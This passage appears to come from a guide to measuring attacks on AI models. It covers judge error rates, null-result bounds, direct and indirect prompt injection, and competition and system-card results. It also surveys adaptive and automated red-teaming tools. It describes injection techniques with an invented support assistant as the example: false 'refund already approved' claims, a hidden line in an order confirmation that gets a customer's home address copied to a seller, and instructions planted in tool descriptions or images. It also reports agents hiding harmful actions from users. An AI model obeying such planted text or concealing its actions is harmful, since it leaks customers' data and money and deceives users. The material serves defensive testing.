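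This raises the question of whether elaborate jailbreaks work better than repeating the plain request. An earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks gave each about 50 tries per request but the unaltered requests only one, whereas a fair test would give both the same number. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to the smaller Llama 2 7B chat model 50 times each, at a very high temperature, they reached a score of 0.83. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 0.88 on that model, and most had scored below 0.6. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so its scores are weak evidence about current models, but the same unequal comparison could be made with any model.

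A measurement can be invalid even when the number of tries matches. Some of the 160 "harmful" requests weren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering the ten about political campaigning would clearly break the relevant policy in one case, arguably in seven and clearly not in two. Many requests asked whether the model could do something forbidden, rather than asking it to do so. A Fernway tester would make the same mistake by asking the assistant whether it can refund undamaged parcels and scoring "yes" as a successful attack.

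### How a judge's mistakes change the rate

Each of these rates depends on a judge, the person, program or model that decides whether an attack succeeded. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge recognises. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. The measured rate combines the two:

measured ASR = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

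Suppose Fernway runs 10,000 automated attempts, of which 100 succeed, and uses a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%. The judge correctly labels 90 of the 100 successes, but it also labels 198 of the 9,900 failures as successes. Fernway would then report 288 successes, about two thirds of them false, and a success rate of 2.9% instead of the true 1%. The judge still labels about 98% of the attempts correctly, so accuracy is a poor guide when successes are rare.

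Counting by goal makes the problem worse because each extra try is another chance for a false positive. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with an FPR of 1% would report success on 39.5% of goals after 50 tries per goal, even if no attack ever worked, assuming the judge's mistakes are independent.

A tester who knows both error rates can also calculate the true rate from the measured one by subtracting the FPR and dividing by TPR − FPR. Here that gives 0.88% ÷ 88%, or 1%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which dates from 1978, and estimates the two error rates from a sample of responses that people have labelled. The sample has to be large when successful attacks are rare. If Fernway's judge had an FPR of 2.5% instead of 2%, the corrected rate would fall from 1% to 0.4%, and at 3% it would be negative.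 Estimating the FPR to within half a percentage point would require people to label about 3,000 failed attempts.

The correction can also go wrong when testers measure a judge's errors on one system and apply them to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that the resulting bias can be severe if the judge can barely tell successes from failures. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that attackers defeat exactly half the time. The judge is 80% accurate on both but makes different kinds of mistakes on each, so the measured success rates average 60% and 46%.

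A simpler option is for Fernway to have someone read all 288 flagged attempts. That would remove the false successes, but it wouldn't find the ten real ones the judge missed.

### Programs, people and models as judges

A program is usually the best judge when a successful attack leaves a trace that software can check. For example, it can check the payment company's test mode for a refund on an undamaged parcel. Text is harder to check. An assistant might tell the customer that it has ignored an instruction to write HERON-41, and a program searching for the canary would wrongly score this as a success. Where possible, the tester should therefore use an action as the canary, such as an email to a particular test address.

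Programs do badly at judging meaning. Many early jailbreak studies counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Nguyen and colleagues compared that rule with a model judge on attacks that translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The attacks' success rate was 96.0% under the phrase rule and 2.7% under the model judge. For one target model, 31 of the 50 final responses had only translated the request back into English. In another experiment, the researchers sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2, 100 times each. The success rate was 100% under the phrase rule, 50% under the model judge, and about 42% by one researcher's informal reading of the answers.

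People are better at deciding whether a reply reveals another customer's address through hints, but they are slow and don't always agree. They also need a written definition of success. People labelled 6,642 responses for *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) and counted compliance as harmful even if the instructions wouldn't work. A team that cared only about usable instructions could label the same responses just as carefully and report a lower success rate.

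Model judges are cheap enough to read every response, but the evidence on their accuracy looks contradictory. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels on two sets of responses. The best judge, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, was right 92.3% of the time on one set and 95.2% on the other, with false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that four widely used judges did little better than chance.

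The two studies differ mainly in which responses the judges read. Mu's first set included plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. *A Coin Flip for Safety* kept only responses that another model judge had already marked as harmful, and people agreed with that judge on 1,437 of the 6,642. So a model judge may sort a mixed set of responses tolerably well and still be nearly useless for checking those already flagged as harmful. Such errors can change how attacks rank. In one comparison, an attack that makes thousands of slightly altered tries came first, but fell to last place once the researchers corrected for false successes.

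One remedy is to get a second verdict on each flagged response. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, included an independent recheck of every apparent success. But a second verdict from more model judges may repeat the first one's mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges were sometimes wrong even when nearly all of them agreed. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) instead replaces the judge's single open-ended verdict with several simpler tasks, which reduces false successes but misses some real ones.

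Another risk at Fernway is that a model judge that reads the planted ticket along with the reply may follow the instruction in the ticket. The tester can reduce this risk by giving the judge only the reply and the definition of success. A sensible setup would use a program to check refunds and emails and a model to sort the replies. A person would then read every reply the model flags, plus a random sample of the rest to estimate how many successes the model misses.

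### When no attack succeeds

A test with no successes limits how high the true success rate is likely to be, but it doesn't show that the rate is zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of roughly 3/n. After 300 failures in a row, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. At a rate of 1%, an attacker would still have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent emails.

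The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios for browser agents. The rule of three gives an upper limit of about 2.3% on the true success rate, provided the scenarios are independent and typical of the attacks being measured. It gives no limit for other kinds of attack or for attackers who adapt to the defence.

An attack's success rate depends as much on the setting as on the attack itself. According to VentureBeat, an attack on the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, which puts the upper limit on its success rate at 1.5%. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking and no extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%. With safeguards, that chance was 57.1%.

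Repeats can also make a null result look stronger than it is. If Fernway's tester sends ten different emails 20 times each and all 200 attempts fail, the 3/n rule gives a limit of 1.5%, but only for those ten emails. The tester has only ten independent examples for estimating the chance that a newly written email would work, so the limit for new emails is about 26% (3/n is slightly too high for such small numbers). A judge that misses some successes raises the limit further. With a TPR of 90%, 300 attempts without a reported success support a limit of about 1.1%.

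Fernway's report could therefore state a null result like this: "We sent 300 different emails from a customer account, and none produced a refund that Fernway didn't owe. The success rate for emails of this kind is probably below 1%. We did not test refund attacks through the help library."

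## Testing for prompt injection

A test for prompt injection checks whether the assistant obeys instructions from writers who lack the authority to give them, whatever the wording. "Please copy this reply to the address below" is an ordinary instruction in Fernway's system prompt, but it is an injection if a stranger wrote it and the assistant obeys. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, which reports the model's safety tests, defines prompt injection more narrowly, as a malicious instruction hidden in tool results. A Fernway tester who adopted that definition would overlook instructions that customers type themselves, as well as well-meant instructions that the assistant should not follow.

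The software developer Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection. An injection is direct when the user types the instruction, and indirect when the instruction is in content that the model reads while doing another task. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) credits Perez and Ribeiro (2022) and Greshake and colleagues (2023) with formalising the distinction. Greshake and colleagues showed that an attacker could compromise real applications without talking to the model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also calls indirect injection agent hijacking.

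### Hard cases

Suppose Ana Reyes forwards a message in which her sister asks Fernway to send the replacement lamp to the sister's flat. If Reyes adds "please do as she asks", the assistant should comply, because Reyes may decide where her own parcel goes. If she forwards the message only for its photos of the damage and the assistant changes the address anyway, it has obeyed an injection, even though the sister meant no harm. Reyes can't pass on authority she lacks, so no covering note would justify a change to someone else's parcel. If she writes "do whatever this says" above a message she hasn't finished reading, the extent of her permission is less clear, but it probably covers only what she could reasonably expect to find there.

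Web pages raise a similar problem. Fernway might one day let the assistant check serial numbers on a lamp maker's website, where a page has instructions for AI agents to search by number rather than by name. The assistant can follow those instructions because they only help with a task Fernway set. If the page also has instructions to sign the customer up for a newsletter, an assistant that follows them has obeyed an injection.

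An instruction can be closely related to the task and still be an injection. In one scenario from Dziemian and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A planted message tells the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Both actions are routine for an email assistant, but here they would cause the user to miss the deadline.

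Users can also overstep their authority. A customer can usually ask for an answer in Spanish, even if the system prompt is in English, but can't declare that the $50 refund limit no longer applies, because only Fernway can change it. Other requests are less clear because they involve settings the operator never thought about, and the tester should ask Fernway about those before scoring anything.

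An outsider forging Reyes's email address is a more unusual case, because the text arrives in the user's position without the user's authority. It fits the definition, but no model could detect the forgery from a well-written email, so the fix belongs in the software that identifies customers.

### Jailbreaks and false information

A jailbreak elicits content that the model shouldn't give to anyone, while an injection may request an action that is harmless in itself, such as marking an email as read. The two can occur together, as when a planted message includes a jailbreak to get past a refusal. But a model that reliably refuses to explain how to build a bomb may still forward a customer's address to a stranger, so a good score on jailbreak tests is weak evidence that a model resists injection.

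False information is harder to separate from prompt injection. If a help article wrongly gives the refund limit as $80 and the assistant repeats it, the assistant is misinformed but has not followed anyone's instructions. A planted note that a refund "has already been approved" is also false, but it is meant to make the assistant issue the refund. Attackers often use such claims. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (2026) gives the example of telling an agent that the user's task is already finished.

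A workable rule is to count a claim as an injection if only someone with authority could make it true. A claim that a refund has been approved counts because only Fernway can approve one, but a report that a lamp is broken doesn't, since anyone can make that report, truthfully or not.

### Listing the channels

For each text source listed at the beginning of the engagement, the tester chooses an attacker's goal and a harmless effect to look for. Help articles and old tickets also belong on the list, but testing them properly requires finding out when the search will retrieve them.

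| Channel | Who outside Fernway can write there | Attacker's goal | Effect to look for in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | Anyone with an email address | A refund Fernway doesn't owe | A refund call for an undamaged test parcel |
| Files and forwarded mail | The customer, or whoever wrote the forwarded text | A customer's home address | A copy of the reply sent to a second test address |
| Images | Whoever made or edited the picture | A refund Fernway doesn't owe | A refund call that quotes a marker found only in the picture |
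| Tool results | A sender who fills in a parcel's delivery note | Scam emails in Fernway's name | An email containing the canary |
| Tool descriptions | The supplier of any connected outside tool | Copies of customers' messages | The canary in the data passed to a tool |
| Web pages | Any site owner | None until the assistant can browse | None yet |

Tool descriptions are easy to overlook. Before a conversation starts, the software gives the model a list of the functions it can call, with a short description of each. Fernway's developers wrote the descriptions for refunds and email. If they connect an outside address checker, however, its supplier writes the description, and the model may read it in every conversation, even if it never checks an address. The supplier could also change the text after Fernway has approved the tool, so the tester should save each description exactly as the model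 received it. To test whether the model follows instructions in a tool description, the tester can connect an invented tool whose description contains an instruction to include a canary when calling some other function.

Images can carry a prompt injection only if the model can read them. An agent that operates a computer through screenshots can read anything on the screen, so Dziemian and colleagues planted instructions in sidebars and advertisements.

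### Running the test

For each channel, the test at Fernway could go like this:

1. Run the customer's ordinary request several times with nothing planted, to see what the assistant normally does.
2. Plant one instruction with its own canary, so that the log shows which channel it came through.
3. Send the ordinary request again from a test customer who knows nothing about the attack.
4. Check that the planted text reached the model.
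5. Look for the effect in the tool calls and sent mail, and then in the reply.
6. Repeat with the same wording, then with different wordings and different customer requests.
7. If the canary works, try the attacker's real goal with invented data and test payments.

A tester who skips the fourth step can record a successful defence when the attack never reached the model. If the assistant never opened the attachment, the tester can't tell from that attempt whether it would have obeyed. Anthropic chose the environments for its browser test so that the model always views the attack.

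The log should also record whether the customer got what they asked for. Help Net Security describes a detection tool, PromptGuard, that discards any email or document it flags as suspicious, including any information the agent needs. Under one attack, an agent using PromptGuard completed the user's task only 16.19% of the time. At Fernway, such a filter would let a malicious seller block a customer's refund by putting suspicious text in the order confirmation.

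### Two tests on the support assistant

In an invented example of direct injection, a tester plays a customer who wants $38 for an undamaged lamp. The tester sends 60 differently worded emails, each claiming that Fernway has already approved the refund. The model calls the refund function six times, and the function rejects every call because the parcel record shows no damage.

No money moved in any of the 60 attempts, so the attack failed every time. By the 3/n rule, the success rate for emails of this kind is below about 5%, but the code is better evidence because the function rejects any parcel without a damage report, whatever the email says. The tester should then find out who can create a damage report. If the assistant writes one whenever a customer complains, an attacker can pass this check by complaining first.

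To test for indirect injection, the tester plays a lamp seller who sends an order confirmation to a test customer. At the bottom, the tester adds an instruction for any assistant that handles the message to send the seller a copy of its answer. The customer forwards the confirmation as proof of purchase and asks for a refund. The instruction reaches the model inside the user message, but the injection is still indirect because the customer neither wrote the instruction nor asked the assistant to follow it.

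In 20 runs without the line, the assistant replies only to the customer. The tester then tries 25 wordings of the line once each, and with two of them the assistant also sends a copy, including the customer's home address, to the seller's test address. When the tester repeats those two wordings 20 times each, one works 11 times and the other once. The customer receives a normal reply each time, so has no reason to suspect anything.

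The attack worked because the model followed the seller's instructions and the email function accepted an address that wasn't the customer's. Fernway can fix the email function quickly by having it send only to the address on the customer's account. On the rerun, the model still tries to send the copy, but the function blocks it. The report should still mention the model's attempts, because the next function Fernway adds may have no such check.

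### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The security firm Gray Swan tested the same fault on a much larger scale in a public competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, which it ran with the UK and US governments' AI institutes and several AI developers. The competition lasted three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes. Dziemian and colleagues published the results in March 2026. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

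The organisers built 41 scenarios. The agent used tools for jobs such as shopping, healthcare and finance in 18 of them, worked on software code in 15, and operated a computer screen in eight. Each scenario had an ordinary user request, a harmful action the attacker had to cause, and a place in an email, file or web page where the attacker could write. The agent then had one turn to respond and could call several tools in that turn.

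Participants saw the whole conversation up to that point and knew which action they had to cause. They could also see which tools the agent had used, but not the full tool definitions. A lamp seller attacking Fernway would know far less, because the seller wouldn't see Reyes's earlier emails and would have to guess the names of the assistant's functions.

Most scenarios used two judges. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action. A language model then scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, with a pass mark of 7 on each. One criterion was always concealment, meaning the reply gave the user no sign of the injection or the harmful action. The model judge never saw the attacker's text, so the injected instruction couldn't influence its scores. Both judges had to agree in 32 scenarios. Seven others used only the program, and two used only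 the model.

About 3.2% of all attempts succeeded. Over the 37 scenarios left after the organisers excluded a trial round, success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even so, participants beat Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of those scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all of them. Anthropic had proposed the competition, but participants saw the models only under random names, which made it hard for them to favour a sponsor's model.

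The concealment rule lowers these figures a lot. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of those also passed the concealment test. For Opus 4.5, only 23.7% of the harmful actions passed, so the model must have acted about four times as often as the 0.5% reported. Whether concealment matters depends on the harm. A user who reads that the assistant has just paid a stranger can phone the bank, but Fernway loses $38 whether or not the action is concealed, so it should look only at the program's verdict.

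Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability, because the participants knew much more than most attackers would. The organisers also asked developers to switch off the filters that some normally run alongside their models. The results don't cover attackers who adjust their approach as a conversation goes on. Even for one turn, they aren't a mathematical upper bound, because each rate is an average over attempts by people of very different skill, and a small number of participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. A skilled attacker with the same information could well beat the average.

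The 8,648 successes also included near-duplicates, because the organisers had removed only exact copies. One participant wrote 63 versions of a message that presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel. With minor changes, that message worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Fernway would therefore learn more from counting the different tricks that work than from counting the emails that work.

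The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. A tester with a collection of old attacks should probably start with the ones that worked on the most resistant models.

Attacks succeeded most often against agents with tools, like Fernway's, at 4.82% of attempts, compared with 2.51% for coding agents. The test may account for some of that gap. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that models resist attacks better in settings that resemble their training, and the coding scenarios used transcripts of real work, whereas a language model simulated some of the tool results.

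### Newer models

Later models do much better. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, reports results from a successor to the Arena with 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked well across several models. That test produced the Opus 5 success rates given earlier, 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15. If the 15 attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the repeated-try formula would give about 3.0%, so some scenarios were probably harder than others.

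Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another company, had a rate of 16.5% within 15 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 3.1% for one attempt and 20.0% for 15. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and its rivals' models through their public services, which may have had some, so this difference didn't favour Claude.

The attacks in that benchmark were fixed in advance. Anthropic also ran tests in which an attacker had refined its methods through practice. The figures below are for models using extended thinking, which lets them reason at length before acting. Each cell shows the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success.

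| Setting | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 with added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | 7.03%; 23 of 40 | 0.56%; 13 of 40 | 0.18%; 4 of 40 |
| Computer screen, 200 attempts per scenario | 7.14%; 7 of 14 | 0.54%; 1 of 14 | 0.25%; 1 of 14 |
| Web browser, 10 attempts per scenario | 31.5%; 81 of 129 | 3.70%; 11 of 129 | 0%; 0 of 129 |

The browser result has attracted the most attention. With protections, the number of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded fell from 11 of 129 (8.5%) to none. The often-quoted fall from 3.7% to zero refers to the share of attempts that succeeded. Against the unprotected model, the roughly 48 successful attempts were all in those 11 scenarios, where more than four in ten attempts succeeded.

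The earlier upper limit of about 2.3% for new scenarios of this kind holds only with the safeguards on. Dividing 3 by Anthropic's 1,290 total attempts gives an upper limit of 0.23%, which would apply only to more attempts at the same 129 scenarios.

Results in one setting are a poor guide to results in another. Claude Mythos 5 had the second-best rate on the fixed benchmark, 2.6% within 15 attempts, but in the browser test without safeguards, attackers succeeded against it in 71 of 129 scenarios. The newest or largest model is not always the safest either, since the older Claude Sonnet 5 allowed fewer successful browser attacks than Opus 5. If Fernway changes its model, the testers need to run the injection tests again.

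The most recent comparison comes from the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which Gray Swan launched on December 1, 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, within 15 attacks, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%. It places Anthropic's models, whose current generation includes Claude Fable 5.2, close behind but gives no figures for them. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which anyone can download, was the most vulnerable at 94.3%. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers but states that it pays for the public ones itself and controls what they report (Gray Swan, 2026).

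Gemini 4 Argon's 2.3% is slightly worse than Opus 5's 2.0% in July, yet Argon is first in the tracker. Either the tracker omits Opus 5 or the two tests differ, so readers shouldn't combine the lists.

OpenAI's scores are even harder to compare. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones in October. Argon's 2.3% failure rate is for attackers given 15 attempts. If OpenAI's 2.87% failure rate on indirect injections counts single attempts, 15 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 35% of the time. The large differences between Anthropic's models suggest that GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed GPT-6 Sol about six weeks later, needs its own test. VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents in 2026 and found that the developers did not even all test the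 same attacks.

### Whether the problem is close to solved

The case for optimism is that these numbers have fallen fast. In about two months, Anthropic cut the success rate of browser attacks on its unprotected Opus models from 31.5% to 3.70%. Its added safeguards check incoming text for planted instructions and block dangerous actions before the software carries them out, so an attacker has to defeat both defenses. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* makes the claim in its title. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully".

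Sceptics doubt that low attack success rates will ever become a guarantee. The newer results do not address David C's point that models have no internal boundary between instructions and data. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, from the time of Opus 4.5, likewise called it "far from a solved problem".

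Recent evidence also supports the sceptics. Attackers beat Opus 5 in four of 40 coding scenarios, even with incoming text under inspection. Help Net Security describes researchers who retrained small models to resist injection. Ready-made attacks then worked less than 0.5% of the time on a public test, but attackers who rewrote their messages over about 250 tries still exploited up to 10% of 40 known weak spots. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, told reporters that attackers now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions.

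*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark built around long office tasks by the security company PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. It also describes itself as the only known benchmark to have beaten Gemini 4 Carbon, which is hard to reconcile with the tracker's 2.5%. The promotional language is therefore worth discounting, but both tests show that attackers can beat the model.

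Much of the disagreement is about what "solved" means. Someone browsing the web with Opus 5 and all its safeguards faces a fairly small risk from the kinds of attack tested so far, and it is reasonable to call that nearly solved. The description doesn't fit every assistant. Fernway may run a cheaper model without Anthropic's safeguards, and its attackers can keep sending emails. At a success rate of 0.2%, 10,000 planted messages would produce about 20 successful attacks.

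Dziemian and colleagues conclude that better-trained models won't be enough, and recommend designs that limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from controlling its actions. Fernway's corrected email function is a small example of such a design. It blocks the copy to the lamp seller however the seller words the request, and will still do so if Fernway switches to a weaker model.

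## Fixed attack lists, adaptive attackers and automated tools

Suppose a security vendor gives Fernway a file of 500 known injection attacks. The developers run them all against the assistant, and every one fails. By the 3/n rule, the true success rate is probably below 0.6%, but only for attacks like those in the file. To conclude that the assistant will resist attackers, Fernway has to assume that the file resembles what attackers will send, that attackers won't change their approach when it fails, and that the 500 attacks use many different techniques. Researchers have tested all three assumptions and found little support for any of them.

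### What a list leaves out

Attacks usually get onto a list because they worked on an earlier system. Developers may since have trained their models to resist them, as can happen with any benchmark.

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, shows how widely success rates can differ between old and new attacks. CAISI tested an agent built on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released three months earlier and which was then among the best models at resisting injection. The tests used AgentDojo, a public test bed where an agent does simulated office, travel, chat and banking tasks while some of the data it reads contains planted instructions. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time.

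Red teamers from CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of the office tasks and measured them on others they had set aside, so they couldn't raise the success rate by fitting the wording to the test tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which suggests that an attacker can practise on one assistant and then attack another without knowing much about it.

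AgentDojo's tasks also had gaps. None tested whether an attacker could make the agent run a program from an untrusted website, send all of a user's files to a stranger, or email a tailored phishing message to everyone the user was due to meet. CAISI added such tasks and often got the agent to carry them out. The vendor's file could have the same kind of gap. If the 500 attacks include no attempt to get a refund, the result doesn't show whether an attacker could get one.

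The mix of tasks also affects the overall score. On five malicious tasks, CAISI's attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, or 80% when each had 25 tries. The agent often ran a malicious script but rarely finished stealing a user's files, so a list with more script tasks and fewer theft tasks would have raised the average success rate against the same agent.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is out of date, but a 2026 model shows a similar gap. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 resisted all the stored human attacks from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. Yet in Anthropic's test, newer attacks beat GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time, so the perfect score on the previous year's attacks was a poor guide to how the model would handle newer ones.

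### Attackers who change their approach

A real attacker can rewrite a message that fails. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations tested 12 published defences against attackers who do this. Two of the defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks, and the other ten to stop prompt injection.

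| How the defence works | Defences tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions or markers to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95% or more |
| Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Uses a separate detector to flag suspicious text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71% for PIGuard, 90% or more for the others |
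| Relies on a check that the attacker doesn't know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | 95% for MELON; Data Sentinel failed in every case |

The developers of most of these defences had originally reported success rates near zero. For MetaSecAlign, the rate rose from 2% to 96%.

The automated attacks all follow the same loop, in which a program proposes text, scores the target's response and uses the most promising versions to write the next ones. For most of the agent tests, Nasr and colleagues used a search in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the planted text based on the target's responses to earlier versions, with up to 800 tries per scenario. They also ran AgentDojo's standard attack, which never changes. It failed every time against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, both with no added defence and with each of seven defences. The search succeeded against the same eight set-ups in 47% to 81% of scenarios.

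Attackers didn't always need to know how a defense worked. MELON, one such defense, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent makes the same tool calls, the planted text probably caused them. On one model, the search beat MELON 76% of the time without information about it, and 95% of the time when the attacking model had a description of how it works.

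Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants collectively beat every challenge, including the 29 scenarios that the search also attempted. The search succeeded in 69% of those. This comparison favours people because it sets the combined results of many participants against a single run of a program. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

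These attackers had hundreds of tries, saw how the agent responded, and in some cases also saw the detector's confidence score. Fernway's lamp seller would see much less, but he could still test his attack. He could buy a lamp from his own shop, open a customer account and forward the order confirmation himself, changing the hidden line each time until a copy of the reply arrived. When the search beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, it typically needed between 14 and 46 tries, depending on the defence. Forty-six emails spread over a few months might not attract much attention.

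Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence may still stop careless attackers even if determined ones can beat it. PIGuard cut the search's success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro from 100% to 71% and raised the typical number of tries from 13 to 46. It also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%, a drop Fernway's customers would notice.

The study's most important limit is its choice of defences. Nasr and colleagues left out designs in which the agent fixes its plan of action before reading any untrusted text, because planted text can't change the plan and the attacks would have failed in most of their scenarios. Such designs suit only some tasks, since an agent often has to read an email before it knows what to do. But because the study left them out, its results are evidence only against defences that depend on a model or detector resisting hostile text, not against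 a check in code like the one in Fernway's email function.

### Thousands of attacks, few techniques

Automated tools can produce thousands of working injections, and developers retrain their models to resist them. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a larger collection of injections produces a more resistant model, using two tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Each tool trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many outputs and becomes more likely to repeat the kinds that earn a reward.

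Both tools attacked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once in 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded in 33% and collected 4,282. He and colleagues then retrained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection and tested both copies on 40 AgentDojo tasks, using three kinds of attack that neither had seen. The most effective of the three hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 47.5% of tasks and the other copy in 27.5%.

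The likely explanation is that a tool rewarded for each success can keep using any trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished. Both tools try to encourage variety, but in ways that mostly reflect wording. RL-Hammer's developers found that their tool could satisfy its variety measures by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. OpenAI had a related problem in early work on GPT-Red, its automated attacker. Wallace and colleagues report that training it against a single model often left it with a narrow set of tricks, and that training it against many different models helped. *AutoPI* (2026) observes that most earlier injection tools aimed for a high success rate and did not specifically aim for variety of technique.

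To measure variety in technique, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each attack redirected the agent, and reduced the descriptions to a set of recurring techniques. They then scored how well those techniques explained attacks from an unrelated source, on a scale from 0 to 1. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving early in the run.

The researchers' own tool, PIPETTE, gives its attacking model an extra reward when a successful attack uses a technique that isn't yet in the collection. Its score reached about 0.60. A large collection isn't harmful in itself, because PIPETTE's was also the largest, with 8,299 attacks, and after the same retraining the most effective unseen attack succeeded in only 20% of tasks.

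The evidence that the larger collection gives a weaker defence is thin. The main result is 19 hijacked tasks against 11, out of 40. If the two sets of results were independent samples, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The researchers tried four combinations of model and training method. The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of them, but the other gaps were only one or two tasks. The 40 tasks were also unusually hard to defend. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* explains that the researchers chose them because simple attacks had already worked on them. The researchers have not checked their technique scores against human judgement, and they don't claim that repetition is the only cause.

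Even so, a count of attacks is weak evidence of coverage, as the Arena participant with 63 versions of one message also showed. Fernway can check the vendor's file in an afternoon by having a tester read 50 of the attacks, note briefly why each should work, and group them by reason. If 40 of them claim that someone has already approved the request, the file tests that technique thoroughly but barely tests most others.

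The PIPETTE experiments also show how much adaptive tests vary in strength. MetaSecAlign failed in 96% of Nasr and colleagues' scenarios but in only 12.5% of He and colleagues' tasks under a similar search. He and colleagues used a much smaller attacking model and about 250 tries instead of 800. Their target model was also smaller, and the attacker hijacked it only 17.5% of the time even without a defence. PIPETTE's best results come from tests against the same fairly weak attacker. Anyone who reports that a system withstood adaptive attacks should state the attacking model, the number of tries and what the attacker could see.

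### How automated tools work

Most automated tools have four parts. An attack generator takes messages from a stored list or has a language model write them. A target connection sends each message to the system under test and collects the response. A judge scores the response, and a loop controls what happens next. A simple scanner moves on to the next message, while an adaptive tool passes the response and score back to the generator, which revises the attack.

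This feedback can make attacks much more successful. In a simulated customer-records system, the attacking agent in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) succeeded about 37% of the time with its first version of an attack and over 85% of the time within three rounds of revision. Wallace and colleagues found that revising attacks succeeded more often than simply repeating them, given the same number of queries.

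At Fernway, most of the work would be connecting the tool to the target. To repeat the lamp seller's attack, the tool has to put text into an order confirmation, forward it from a test customer's account, wait for the reply and fetch the tool calls from the log. A tool that sends its messages straight to the model would not test the email function. The judge can be a short program that checks whether a copy has reached the seller's test address.

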